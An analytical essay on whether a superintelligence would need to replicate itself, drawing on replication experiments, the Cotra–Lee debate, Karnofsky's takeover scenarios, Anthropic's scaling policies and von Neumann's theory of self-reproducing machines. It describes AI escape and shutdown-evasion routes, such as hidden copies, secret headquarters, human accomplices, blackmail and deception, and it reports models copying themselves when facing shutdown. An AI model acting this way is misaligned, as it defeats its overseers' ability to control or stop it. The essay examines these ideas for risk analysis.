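# Would a machine superintelligence need to replicate itself, and how hard would that be?

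## What the claim says and what counts as self-replication

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. Bacteria and computer worms both do this. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could do so.

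Some writers on the dangers of AI hold that a superintelligence could change or threaten the world only if it could replicate itself, and several of them add that it would do this easily. Either claim could be true without the other. Replication might be necessary, for example, but take a century to achieve.

### Who has made the claim

The boldest version of the claim comes from computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) called self-replication without human help "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings". In support, they cited the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which they summarized as warning that the ability to self-replicate and self-improve is *sufficient* for AI to outsmart humanity one day. But a sufficient step need not be an essential one, and the Fudan team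 treat the two as if they were the same.

The principles contain neither idea. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could bring "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The signatories, who include more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, want strict safety and control measures for such systems, but they do not mention outsmarting anyone. The news site GeekWire printed the same sentence in 2017, so a later edit does not explain the difference between the principle and the Fudan reading. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* nonetheless repeated that reading, telling its readers that the signatories had warned that self-replicating AI could one day outsmart humanity. The principles are good evidence that many experts thought replication dangerous enough to control, but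 not that they thought it necessary.

Other writers tie the need for self-replication to killing all people, which is narrower than outsmarting them. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes both halves of the claim. It argues that robots must build robots until their industry rivals the whole world economy, and that the first stage of this may take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is more careful about what the requirement applies to. She argues that AI systems would have to be able to survive without people before wiping them out, or they would die too. But she also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while humans still did key physical jobs for them.

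*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, counts against any general requirement for self-replication. It lists five things that shape the danger: capability, autonomy, access, strategic competence and persistence, which is a system's capacity to keep operating over time. But it says that not every path to catastrophe needs all five, since a single consequential act could matter without prolonged operation.

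Opinions differ even more on how hard replication would be. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could already replicate themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says some barriers remain but suggests that they could fall within a few generations of models. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee estimate when a different achievement might happen, an AI population that could grow with no humans alive. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. A post from the research group AI Impacts describes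 current systems as nowhere close.

The Fudan team reports that self-replication has already happened, while Cotra, Lee and AI Impacts report that it is nowhere near happening. Both can be right because they use the term differently. The Fudan team means a program that starts a second copy of itself on a computer, while the others mean replication that includes mines, power stations and chip factories.

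### What a copy of an AI consists of

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, which training adjusts whenever the network makes mistakes. Engineers call the resulting numbers *weights*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so whoever has a copy of them has a copy of the model.

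*Parameters* are the individual numbers in the weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The models in the 2024 Fudan paper have about 70 billion. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and engineers can shrink that to about 35 gigabytes by storing each number less precisely. At either size, the model is a file that a computer can copy exactly.

A model file does nothing until a computer runs it. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and for a large model it takes a computer with a lot of memory and, usually, specialised chips. The need for these chips limits copying much more than disk space does.

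Even a running model only turns input into output. To act, it needs a *harness*, the program around it that lets it run commands and use tools. Many researchers call this scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting the weights as part of the model but not its standing instructions or any database it consults. Someone who copied only an AI agent's weights would therefore have an equally capable model with no tools, records or task.

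An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers of such models usually don't release the training data or the software they trained with, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes them from fully open-source models. It also stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Whether a model is open or closed matters a good deal for replication, because an agent built on an open-weight model can download a copy of its own weights from a public website, while one built on a closed model would have to get them out of the company that guards them.

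Many agents send requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers and act on the replies, so they never hold the model's weights. If such an agent copies its harness to a second machine, both harnesses still call the same remote model, and both stop when the company turns that model off. Pan and colleagues excluded closed models from their 2025 study for this reason. Their working definition requires a running, separate copy with the same functionality, on a device that the system can access. The copy has to start up, answer requests and keep running if the original stops, so copying the files is not enough. It must also be able to replicate itself, which an ordinary installation of a downloaded model cannot do.

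Other definitions are stricter or much broader. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only copies that a system places on other machines or clusters without human supervision. This would exclude the Fudan team's 2024 trials, ten per model, in which the task was to start a second instance on the same device. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts earning the money to pay for computers and adapting to security measures as part of replication. These tasks are so different from launching another program that a success rate for one does not predict success at the other.

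### From a rented server to a chip factory

Software replication is the copying of an AI model and the programs it needs onto computers that already exist. For example, a model running on a rented server could copy its weights and harness to another rented server and start them there. This can be fast, since nobody has to build anything. However, every copy relies on a computer that people made, an electricity grid that people run, and a server owner who expects payment.

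Now suppose that AI systems run a robot factory. The robots assemble more robots and put up more factory halls, but the factory buys its chips from an outside supplier. This is hardware replication, the building of new machines from raw materials or bought parts. The number of machines in the world goes up, which software copying can never achieve. The supplier keeps a veto, though, and chips are about the hardest part of a robot to make for oneself. (Engineers call the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply its *closure*.)

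The factory system that makes its own chips has to mine its raw materials and repair what it has already built as it wears out. Self-sufficiency is the ability of a machine population to maintain and enlarge itself without human labour. Cotra's test for it in Planned Obsolescence is whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. On hardware like today's, the work she lists includes mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching them into chips, and constructing the buildings that house the chips and the power sources that supply them.

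Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be capable of running a power station and still fail the test because humans had kept that job and no robots were ready to take over. She considers this an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can.

An AI population could also be partly self-sufficient. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra asked about one that needed only a thousand humans, unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directed them. Lee agreed that some such arrangement could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought the number of humans was absurdly low. He guessed tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered across the world. For example, if a resource comes from a mine in Chile,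 somebody has to be at that mine.

A model's success in copying itself between servers is thus weak evidence about the robot factory and almost none about the chip industry. Obstacles to replicating hardware also don't show that a program can't copy itself. AI Impacts points out that AI depends on a power grid with many parts that break, and on people who make and fit the replacements. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could outlive humanity soon, but it wouldn't stop a program from spreading across computers while people still maintain the grid.

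### Improvement and inclination

Principle 22 distinguishes self-improvement, which raises quality, from replication, which raises quantity. Discussions of replication often conflate the two, as the Fudan summary of Asilomar does. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines, which would design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* warns that nearly all safety work of several current kinds would be useless if such an explosion came overnight. One system on one computer could in principle start one, and a computer worm can copy itself for years without improving.

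Each process can still help the other. Cotra notes that AI systems short of hardware could distill themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Such improvements would eventually run out, and growth would then require new machines. She also expects a self-sufficient AI population to train much more capable successors, but leaves this out of her definition to keep the threshold low.

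Ability also differs from inclination. A system is able to replicate if it succeeds when told to, and inclined to replicate if it tries without being told. In 2024, Pan and colleagues instructed their models to "replicate yourself" and none refused, which is evidence of ability and obedience. Their 2025 paper adds cases in which a system copied itself to another machine without being told to. However, the researchers had arranged for the system to come across signs, during an unrelated task, that humans meant to shut it down.

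The best figures on the difference between the ability to replicate and the inclination to do so come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between 2023 and 2025, its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60%, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts in the same tests. This is reassuring about the models tested, but less so about a superintelligence with long-range goals of its own, which might see copying itself as a way to achieve almost any of them. The absence of spontaneous attempts also offers no protection from a person who deliberately tells a model to replicate.

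### Twenty doublings

Replication gets so much attention because copies can make more copies, so the total can grow exponentially. If one system makes a copy, and every system then makes one copy per round, the total doubles each round, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds and 1,048,576 after twenty. If only the original made copies, reaching the larger total would take more than a million rounds.

Numbers on this scale could matter even without superior intelligence. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems with human-level ability could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in population and resources.

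The arithmetic is more alarming when the doubling time, the time a population of replicators takes to double, is short. Twenty doublings take less than a day if each copy is ready within an hour, and twenty years if each takes a year to build. In their debate, Cotra gave Lee the example of a robot industry that makes 1,000 robots in one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. After ten years of such doubling, yearly output would be just over a million.

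Perfect doubling also assumes that every attempt succeeds and no copy is lost. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the share of all copies that fail or that somebody removes in each round. The population then grows on average by a factor of (1 + *p*)(1 − *d*) per round. If *p* is one half and there are no losses, the factor is 1.5, and reaching a million copies takes about 34 rounds instead of 20. If every attempt succeeds but half the population is lost each round, the factor is 1, and the population doesn't grow on average. Lee's main worry about robots is about such losses. A robot that runs for a week before it has to go back to the factory adds little to a growing workforce, however fast the factory builds new ones.

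Even under ideal conditions, the doubling stops when hosts, power or parts run out. If the world held 10,000 computers that a given model could reach and run on, a population that began with one copy would reach 8,192 at the thirteenth doubling and could not complete the fourteenth. The robot factory is limited by its chip supplier. If each robot needs one chip and the supplier ships 10,000 a month, the factory can add at most 10,000 robots a month, however many robots are available to assemble them, so growth becomes linear. A factory system that makes its own chips would instead be limited by ore, energy and land. Cotra expects growth of that kind to continue until it nears hard physical limits, which for anyone who doubts that machines could settle space means the carrying capacity of the Earth.

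## Does superintelligence need to replicate itself to matter?

Writers who say that a superintelligence would have to replicate itself rarely set the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction looks like this:

1. To change or threaten the world, an AI system must do an enormous amount of work and must keep going when people try to stop it.
2. A single system running in one place can do neither, because its working time is limited and someone can switch it off.
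3. It can become many systems in many places only by copying itself.
4. Therefore a superintelligence can change or threaten the world only if it replicates itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. A system doesn't always have to withstand opposition to change the world. One that designed a cheap and lasting malaria vaccine would change the world, and hardly anyone would try to stop it. It is also unclear how much a superintelligence could get done in one place, since by definition it would work far better than a person. The weakest premise is that a system can become numerous only by copying itself, because AI companies already make copies of their systems.

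### Copies that owners make

A company that sells access to a model runs many copies of it at once. When demand rises, the company's software, not the model, loads the same weights onto more chips. A superintelligence could therefore exist in as many copies as its owner's computers can run, without having to copy itself.

Karnofsky worked out how numerous that might be in his 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He supposed that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for the training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. Dividing the training cost by the running cost gives the total running time that the same computation would buy:

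10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The company could run 300 million copies for a year each with as much computation as it had used for training. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends entirely on the ratio of the two costs. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would give 30 million copies instead of 300 million. He says that using all her central assumptions would strengthen his point but delay the scenario. He treats 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips, which he thinks could quickly lead to a population of billions. The owner has good reason to help, since each copy does paid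 work.

Someone could defend the claim that a superintelligence must replicate itself to matter by counting copies its owners make, but this would make the claim nearly empty. A popular novel exists in millions of copies, and nobody calls it self-replicating. Tests of whether models can copy themselves would also be irrelevant to the claim, because an owner can make a million copies of a model that fails all of them.

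A better reply is that the owner's copies stay under the owner's control. The company could stop all 300 million of them with one decision, but it couldn't stop copies running on computers it didn't know about. Large numbers are also dangerous only if the copies act together against people, which Karnofsky assumes in that essay for the sake of argument. Copying by owners can therefore get enough work done, but it doesn't by itself prevent the owners from shutting the copies down.

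Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately keep human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers, a situation he describes with researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more machines, while looking from outside like a finance firm with large computing bills. Self-copying would matter a great deal in this world because nobody else would be making the copies and few rival AIs would be competing for server space. Limiting how many copies owners may run would therefore make unauthorised copying more important.

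### Five things a superintelligence might do

A superintelligence could change or threaten the world in very different ways, and some require replication more than others. The table lists software and hardware replication separately.

| Outcome | Must the AI copy its own software? | Must machines build machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming science and the economy as a service | No, its owners make the copies | No |
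| Serving a human group that seeks power | No, the group makes the copies | No |
| Surviving an attempt to shut it down | Usually, unless it has human help or can prevent the attempt | No, while people maintain the computers |
| Taking control while people still run industry | Not always, though it would help | No |
| Outlasting humanity | Yes, onto each new generation of computers | Yes, to the point of self-sufficiency |

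A superintelligence run as a service could have enormous effects even if its owners decided every day how many copies to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, considers possible. Progress might stall, though today's systems would still reshape the economy. AI development might become largely automatic while people still set its direction, letting a company of 100 people do the work of 100,000. Or AI systems might design their own successors. If each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies does one person's work, they would be enough for about 3,000 companies like those in the second scenario, and the companies' owners could start every copy. Even a system that designed its successor would not have to copy itself, since the company could train and run the successor as it does now.

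Models have already begun to do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is much easier than having a new idea, and Anthropic sells models, so it benefits from such figures. But the figures do show models taking over scientific work that people give them, without replicating themselves.

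Self-replication would also leave some limits in place. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that even a self-improving intelligence could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. Making more copies would not shorten a twenty-year drug study.

A small group seeking power would need even less from the machine. Rulers have always depended on officials, analysts and soldiers who could refuse to go along. If AI systems did much of that work, fewer people could refuse, and the group could start as many copies as its computers could run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, addresses this possibility. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Outsiders would have to steal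 the weights first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic had built restricted computing clusters to make such theft harder. In either case, people would do the copying, so the model would not need to be able to replicate itself.

### Surviving the off switch

The case that a superintelligence needs to replicate itself is much stronger once people want to turn it off. If the only copy runs in one building, the owner can shut it down in minutes, but copies elsewhere could keep running.

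Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities have a 90% chance of finding and shutting down any one hidden copy within a year, and that finding one doesn't help them find the others. A single copy then has a 10% chance of lasting the year. With 50 copies, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But if the survivors make no new copies, the chance that any of the 50 is still running after two years is only about 39%. Spare copies delay a complete shutdown, but a system that faces a determined search year after year has to keep replacing the ones it loses, which is self-replication in the full sense.

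The example is too favorable to the AI in one respect. Copies of the same program tend to need similar hardware and leave similar traces, so finding one would probably help investigators find the rest. If finding one exposed all 50, they would be little safer than a single copy.

A superintelligence could also survive with little or no copying. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes AIs that set up a "headquarters", a place where they can run servers without fear of interruption. Human allies might rent the building and the machines so that it looked like ordinary human property. The AIs might also stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do their assigned work. They might get a government to agree to protect them, or become dangerous enough that other governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries are today. A system that hid inside its owner's data centre would not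 have to move, while one with a human accomplice would need only a single copy outside the owner's reach, which the accomplice could make.

These scenarios are informed guesses, as Karnofsky says, but they show that a system doesn't have to replicate itself to survive a shutdown. It must either stop people from attempting one or have at least one working copy they can't reach. Self-replication is the most general way to get such a copy because it doesn't depend on anyone's help.

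Replication also doesn't guarantee survival. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) described a possible future model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, but that people could still stop "with focused human intervention". The policy put systems that could survive concerted human resistance in a separate, higher class. Similarly, a computer worm can circulate for years mainly because nobody thinks removing the last copies is worth the effort.

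### People as hands

Taking control of a society takes physical work, such as guarding buildings and driving lorries. A superintelligence might not need robots for this. People already do such work for others they have never met, because they are paid, because someone has persuaded them, or because someone with authority has told them to.

Payment is the simplest of these. Karnofsky suggests in the Cold Takes essay that AIs could earn money by trading on financial markets or doing research, then rent servers through a human ally or by posing as an ordinary customer. Renting server time rarely requires anyone to turn up in person, so an AI could sign the contract digitally and wire the money. For persuasion, he lists manipulation, deception and blackmail, as well as honest offers, such as a promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Command would work through institutions that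 people already obey. An AI with leverage over a political leader, or over the head of a company that runs many AIs, could use that person's organisation.

All of this requires some security from shutdown and probably a great many copies of the AI, which its owners would have made for their own reasons. The AI doesn't have to build any robots, because human factories keep producing chips and human crews keep repairing the power grid. This supports Cotra's view that a takeover could plausibly come before self-sufficiency.

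Human helpers are unreliable, however. They talk, change their minds and ask for more money. If each of 100 helpers who know about the plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, it has only a 37% chance of staying secret for that year. Karnofsky answers that many helpers need not know whom they are working for. This may be right for the person who delivers server racks, but it is much less convincing for soldiers ordered to arrest a government. The difficulty of controlling people is a good reason to doubt that such a takeover would be easy, but it isn't a reason to think that the AI must replicate, since more copies could help to watch the helpers but would not make them more loyal.

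An AI might also affect the future by influencing its successors. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive work. Such a system might sabotage its developer's training of later models, or distort the evidence used to judge their safety. If a later model then pursued the earlier one's aims, those aims would outlast the earlier model even if nobody copied its weights. The company would have built and distributed the successor, believing it to be safe.

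### Outliving the people

The claim that a superintelligence must replicate itself holds most strongly if it is to outlast humanity. With no people left, the machines could run on stored parts for a while, but they would eventually have to make all their own replacements. This would be true even if their population never grew, because replacing machines as they wear out is still replication.

An AI could wipe out humanity without being able to survive on its own. A system that placed no value on its own future could take part in a catastrophe and then stop working when the power grid failed. People could also use an AI to design a weapon that kills far more people than they intended, whether or not the AI survived. The argument that AI must become self-sufficient before it could wipe out humanity therefore depends on the AI caring whether it, or the work toward its goals, continues. That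 is a reasonable assumption about a superintelligence with long-range goals, because most such goals need someone to keep working on them, but it isn't a safe assumption about every powerful system that people might build.

Where the assumption holds, the AI's dependence on people gives them some protection. A superintelligence that needed miners, engineers and chip workers would have reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. They would also have some bargaining power, since a strike at the power stations would threaten the AI directly. But they could not strike lightly, because people depend on the same stations.

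How much protection this gives people depends on how many of them the AI needs and for how long. Needing workers gives it no reason to protect people whose work it doesn't need, or to let the workers have any say in how they are governed. Lee's guess of tens of millions of essential workers, if correct, would still leave out more than 99% of humanity. And an AI that had already taken control could order its human workers to build the robots and factories that would eventually replace them, so hardware replication would come after the takeover. A government that waited for robot factories before worrying about a takeover would have waited too long, though the factories would be a warning that machines might soon be able to do without people.

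### How developers have ranked the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication a lower priority in their safety rules than they once did. In September 2023, Anthropic named deliberate misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two general sources of catastrophic risk. The second meant that systems might spread and act against their designers' wishes. The company promised stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, and said it would pause training if the safeguards weren't ready.

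Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold. The test would use tasks simpler than full replication, each of which would take an expert about two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger the safeguards. A model that succeeds on one try in fifteen has about an even chance of passing a task. Anthropic did not expect a model at this level to escape, and thought it unlikely to get past even simple security or to last long in the real world. It worried more that somebody would steal the model and misuse it, and the safeguards were mainly defences against theft.

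In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer bring in the stronger standard automatically. According to the log of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and it now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for the higher standard. In the same update, Anthropic in effect replaced self-replication with self-improvement by adding a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research, which it said could bring rapid and unpredictable advances.

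A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found it unsettling that the company had downgraded the threshold without explaining why. This is a little unfair, since the log does give a reason, but that reason is a bare judgement with no account of what the company had learned in the meantime. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another outside commentary, noted that the 2023 rules dealt with "containment", which covers both thieves and a model that steals its own weights, while the new rules dealt only with security. Apart from a remark in brackets that autonomous replication might deserve attention, the commentary found nothing in the new rules about a model escaping.

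Anthropic removed the checkpoint itself in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The version it published then has four thresholds, which concern known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, opportunities for serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Replication appears only in the log of earlier changes. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it, none specific to replication: tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

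A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 still lists escape and independent operation among eight ways a model might do serious harm. But replication is no longer one of the most prominent concerns. According to Mathur, the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in December 2026 rests on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of development. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly moved autonomous replication into a category for research in its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

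These decisions fit the view that AI could do great harm without copying itself, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The companies were writing rules for models they expected to build within a few years, and they have an interest in rules they can meet. The only specific reason Anthropic gave applied only to the modest abilities in the original test. In 2023 the company had set a threshold one safety level higher for a model that could replicate and evade shutdown indefinitely. That higher level also covered AI that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons.

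## Arguments from mathematics and biology that replication is easy

Most of the arguments that replication would be easy predate modern AI. They rest on a piece of mathematics from the 1940s, the example of bacteria, and the definition of superintelligence.

### Von Neumann's machine

A machine that builds whatever its blueprint describes needs a blueprint of itself to make a copy of itself. But the blueprint is part of the machine, so a complete blueprint would have to contain a smaller blueprint, and so on forever. *Go Forth and Replicate*, a 2001 Scientific American article by the computer scientists Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, compares this to an architect who tries to draw a perfect plan of her own studio. If she leaves the plan out of the drawing, the builders will leave a blank space where the plan should be.

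By September 1948, when von Neumann read *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at a symposium in Pasadena, he had found a way out. His machine has four parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle, two nanotechnology researchers, label them as follows:

- A constructor, *A*, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- A copier, *B*, duplicates a description without acting on it.
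- A controller, *C*, switches the constructor and the copier on in turn.
- A description, *f*(*A* + *B* + *C*), tells the constructor how to build *A*, *B* and *C*. Von Neumann imagined it as a tape.

The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. The controller first starts the copier, which makes a second tape. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads the original tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the machine attaches the second tape to its offspring. The result is a second (*A* + *B* + *C*) + *f*(*A* + *B* + *C*), which can replicate in the same way.

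In the architect's case, the plan would show a photocopier in the studio but not the plan itself. Once the builders had finished the studio, they would copy the plan on its photocopier and leave the copy on the desk. This stops the regress because a photocopier works the same way whatever is on the page. It can copy a thousand pages as well as one, so a more complicated machine needs a longer tape but not a more complicated copier.

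Von Neumann wanted his machine to do more than copy itself. If the tape also describes another machine, *D*, each offspring comes with a *D* attached, so the replicator can make useful products. Later generations also inherit accidental changes to the tape, which allows the machines to evolve. Von Neumann's scheme allows offspring to be as complex as their parents, or more so. This was surprising because factories are usually more complicated than their products. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, it had seemed that machines making machines could only get simpler.

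Living cells use their genes in the same two ways, as biologists discovered in the decade after von Neumann proposed his scheme. Enzymes copy a cell's DNA without interpreting it, and the cell's protein-making machinery follows the DNA as instructions. So a machine that copies itself is logically possible, and cells are physical systems that work on much the same plan. We can't tell from the proof how much work it would take to build such a machine, or where its parts would come from.

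### What the proof takes for granted

Von Neumann first imagined a physical machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. Freitas and Merkle report that it might have needed as few as eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a girder, a welder, a cutter and a "muscle" that contracted when stimulated. The machine would catch a passing part and test it to find out what kind it was. A girder, for instance, would carry no signal, and a muscle would contract. If the machine needed a different kind, it would throw the part back and try another.

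This leaves out most of manufacturing, including mining the metal and making the muscles. Von Neumann also left out energy, perhaps intending to add a battery later. He died in 1957 without having finished designing the machine. One estimate from the 1950s, which Freitas and Merkle cite, was that it would need at least 32,000 parts and a tape of 150,000 bits. (A bit is the information in one choice between two options.) Other estimates were hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts.

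Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts mattered. In a 1949 lecture quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, he said that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". Freitas and Merkle describe a machine with a steady supply of robots that are 99.99% complete. It could replicate by adding the last piece to each one, but somebody would still have to make the rest of each robot, possibly at great expense.

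To make the argument more exact, von Neumann used a *cellular automaton*, a grid of squares that all change at the same time according to one fixed rule. In his version, each square can be in any of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states on the grid. His constructor extends an arm over blank squares and sends signals that turn them into the pattern the tape describes. It is called a *universal constructor* because it can build any pattern of a certain kind.

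A machine in von Neumann's cellular automaton never runs out of parts, because the supply of blank squares is unlimited and each becomes a working component when it receives the right signal. Stevens, a physicist who built a simulation with moving parts instead, pointed out that cellular automata have no notion of material parts. Even so, the universal constructor is enormous. In *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998), Sipper puts it at between 50,000 and 200,000 squares and says that the literature disagrees about the number. Umberto Pesavento came close to a full simulation in 1995, using 32 states per square instead of 29, but the tape was too large for him to show the machine replicating. Several newer implementations have followed.

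A universal constructor is universal only with respect to a particular set of parts and rules, and it doesn't automatically belong to the class of things it can build. For example, a robot arm might be able to assemble anything made of plates and bolts but be unable to make the microchip that controls it. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, says von Neumann avoided this difficulty by considering only machines that stay inert until something starts them. McMullin adds that universality is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

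Later work showed how much simpler a replicator can be. In 1984 Christopher Langton gave up universal construction and designed a loop of only 86 squares that copies itself. Reggia and colleagues got this down to five. With the right rules, a pattern can even replicate without a machine. Scientific American describes a grid on which a square becomes a plus sign if exactly one of its four neighbours is a plus sign, and otherwise becomes empty. A single plus sign turns into four, and these go on to multiply, but only because the rule itself produces the copies. A very small replicator may therefore mean that replication is easy, or only that somebody chose rules that make it easy.

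### The argument from life

Bacteria have no brains, yet some divide every twenty minutes under good conditions. The argument is that if something that cannot think can copy itself, then replication can't require much intelligence, and a superintelligence would have more than enough.

Bacteria are better evidence than the grid in one respect, because they are physical. They build themselves from fairly simple ingredients, such as sugar, salts and water, which shows that a material object can make a complete copy of itself.

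The fact that bacteria replicate doesn't show that replication is easy to design, because bacteria didn't have to invent the process they carry out. Similarly, people can digest food without knowing any biochemistry, but that doesn't make an artificial digestive system easy to design. A superintelligence running on chips would have inherited no machinery for making more chips. It might make use of bacteria, which are excellent replicators, but they produce more bacteria rather than chips.

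Freitas and Merkle say that the first replicators may have appeared about 800 million years after the Earth formed, and that human-level intelligence took another 3.5 to 3.85 billion years. They take this as evidence that replication is simpler than intelligence. The order of events doesn't support them, because natural selection works only on things that already replicate, so replication had to come first however hard it was. The lengths of time are more relevant, but intelligence took only four or five times as long as replication, and 800 million years is still a long time.

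In 1949, von Neumann said the first organisms were so unlikely that their existence was "a miracle of the first magnitude". In his view, it was less miraculous only because one organism can produce many in suitable surroundings.

However, evolution is a poor guide to how long a good designer would take, because it has no foresight. Engineers went from gliders to jet aircraft in far less time than evolution needed to produce a bird. Evolution's other advantage, self-assembly, is harder to match. Many biological molecules fold into shape and stick together on their own, so a cell doesn't need a robot arm to position each one, whereas the parts of a gearbox have to be put together. An AI could try to design machines that used chemistry in the same way, but it would then be inventing a new technology rather than copying a known one.

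### Counting the information

Freitas and Merkle make the argument more quantitative by comparing the amount of information needed to describe a replicator with the amount a human mind holds. The table lists some of the figures they collected.

| Item | Information in bits |
|---|---|
| Simplest software replicators | 16 to 808 |
| A pair of simple mechanical blocks that can replicate | 364 |
| Machine that assembles a copy of itself from bins of parts (a 1961 estimate) | about 1,500 |
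| Human genome | 6 billion |
| What a person can consciously recall (low estimate) | 1.6 billion |
| Human brain, at one bit per connection between nerve cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Everything a person experiences in a lifetime | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

They also estimate that a human-equivalent computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that a hypothetical microscopic robot that repairs cells would need at most 10⁹. They conclude that replication is "a rather simple activity when compared to intelligence".

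A bacterium makes a good test. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, which gives

4.6 million × 2 = 9.2 million bits,

or a little over a megabyte. For the mind, Freitas and Merkle cite Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan quoted him as claiming that a million bits might be enough for a true intellect, if they were all in the right place. On that figure, *E. coli* needs nine times as much information as a mind, which is the opposite of what Freitas and Merkle conclude. They get the result they want by comparing Minsky's million bits with the simplest software replicators instead.

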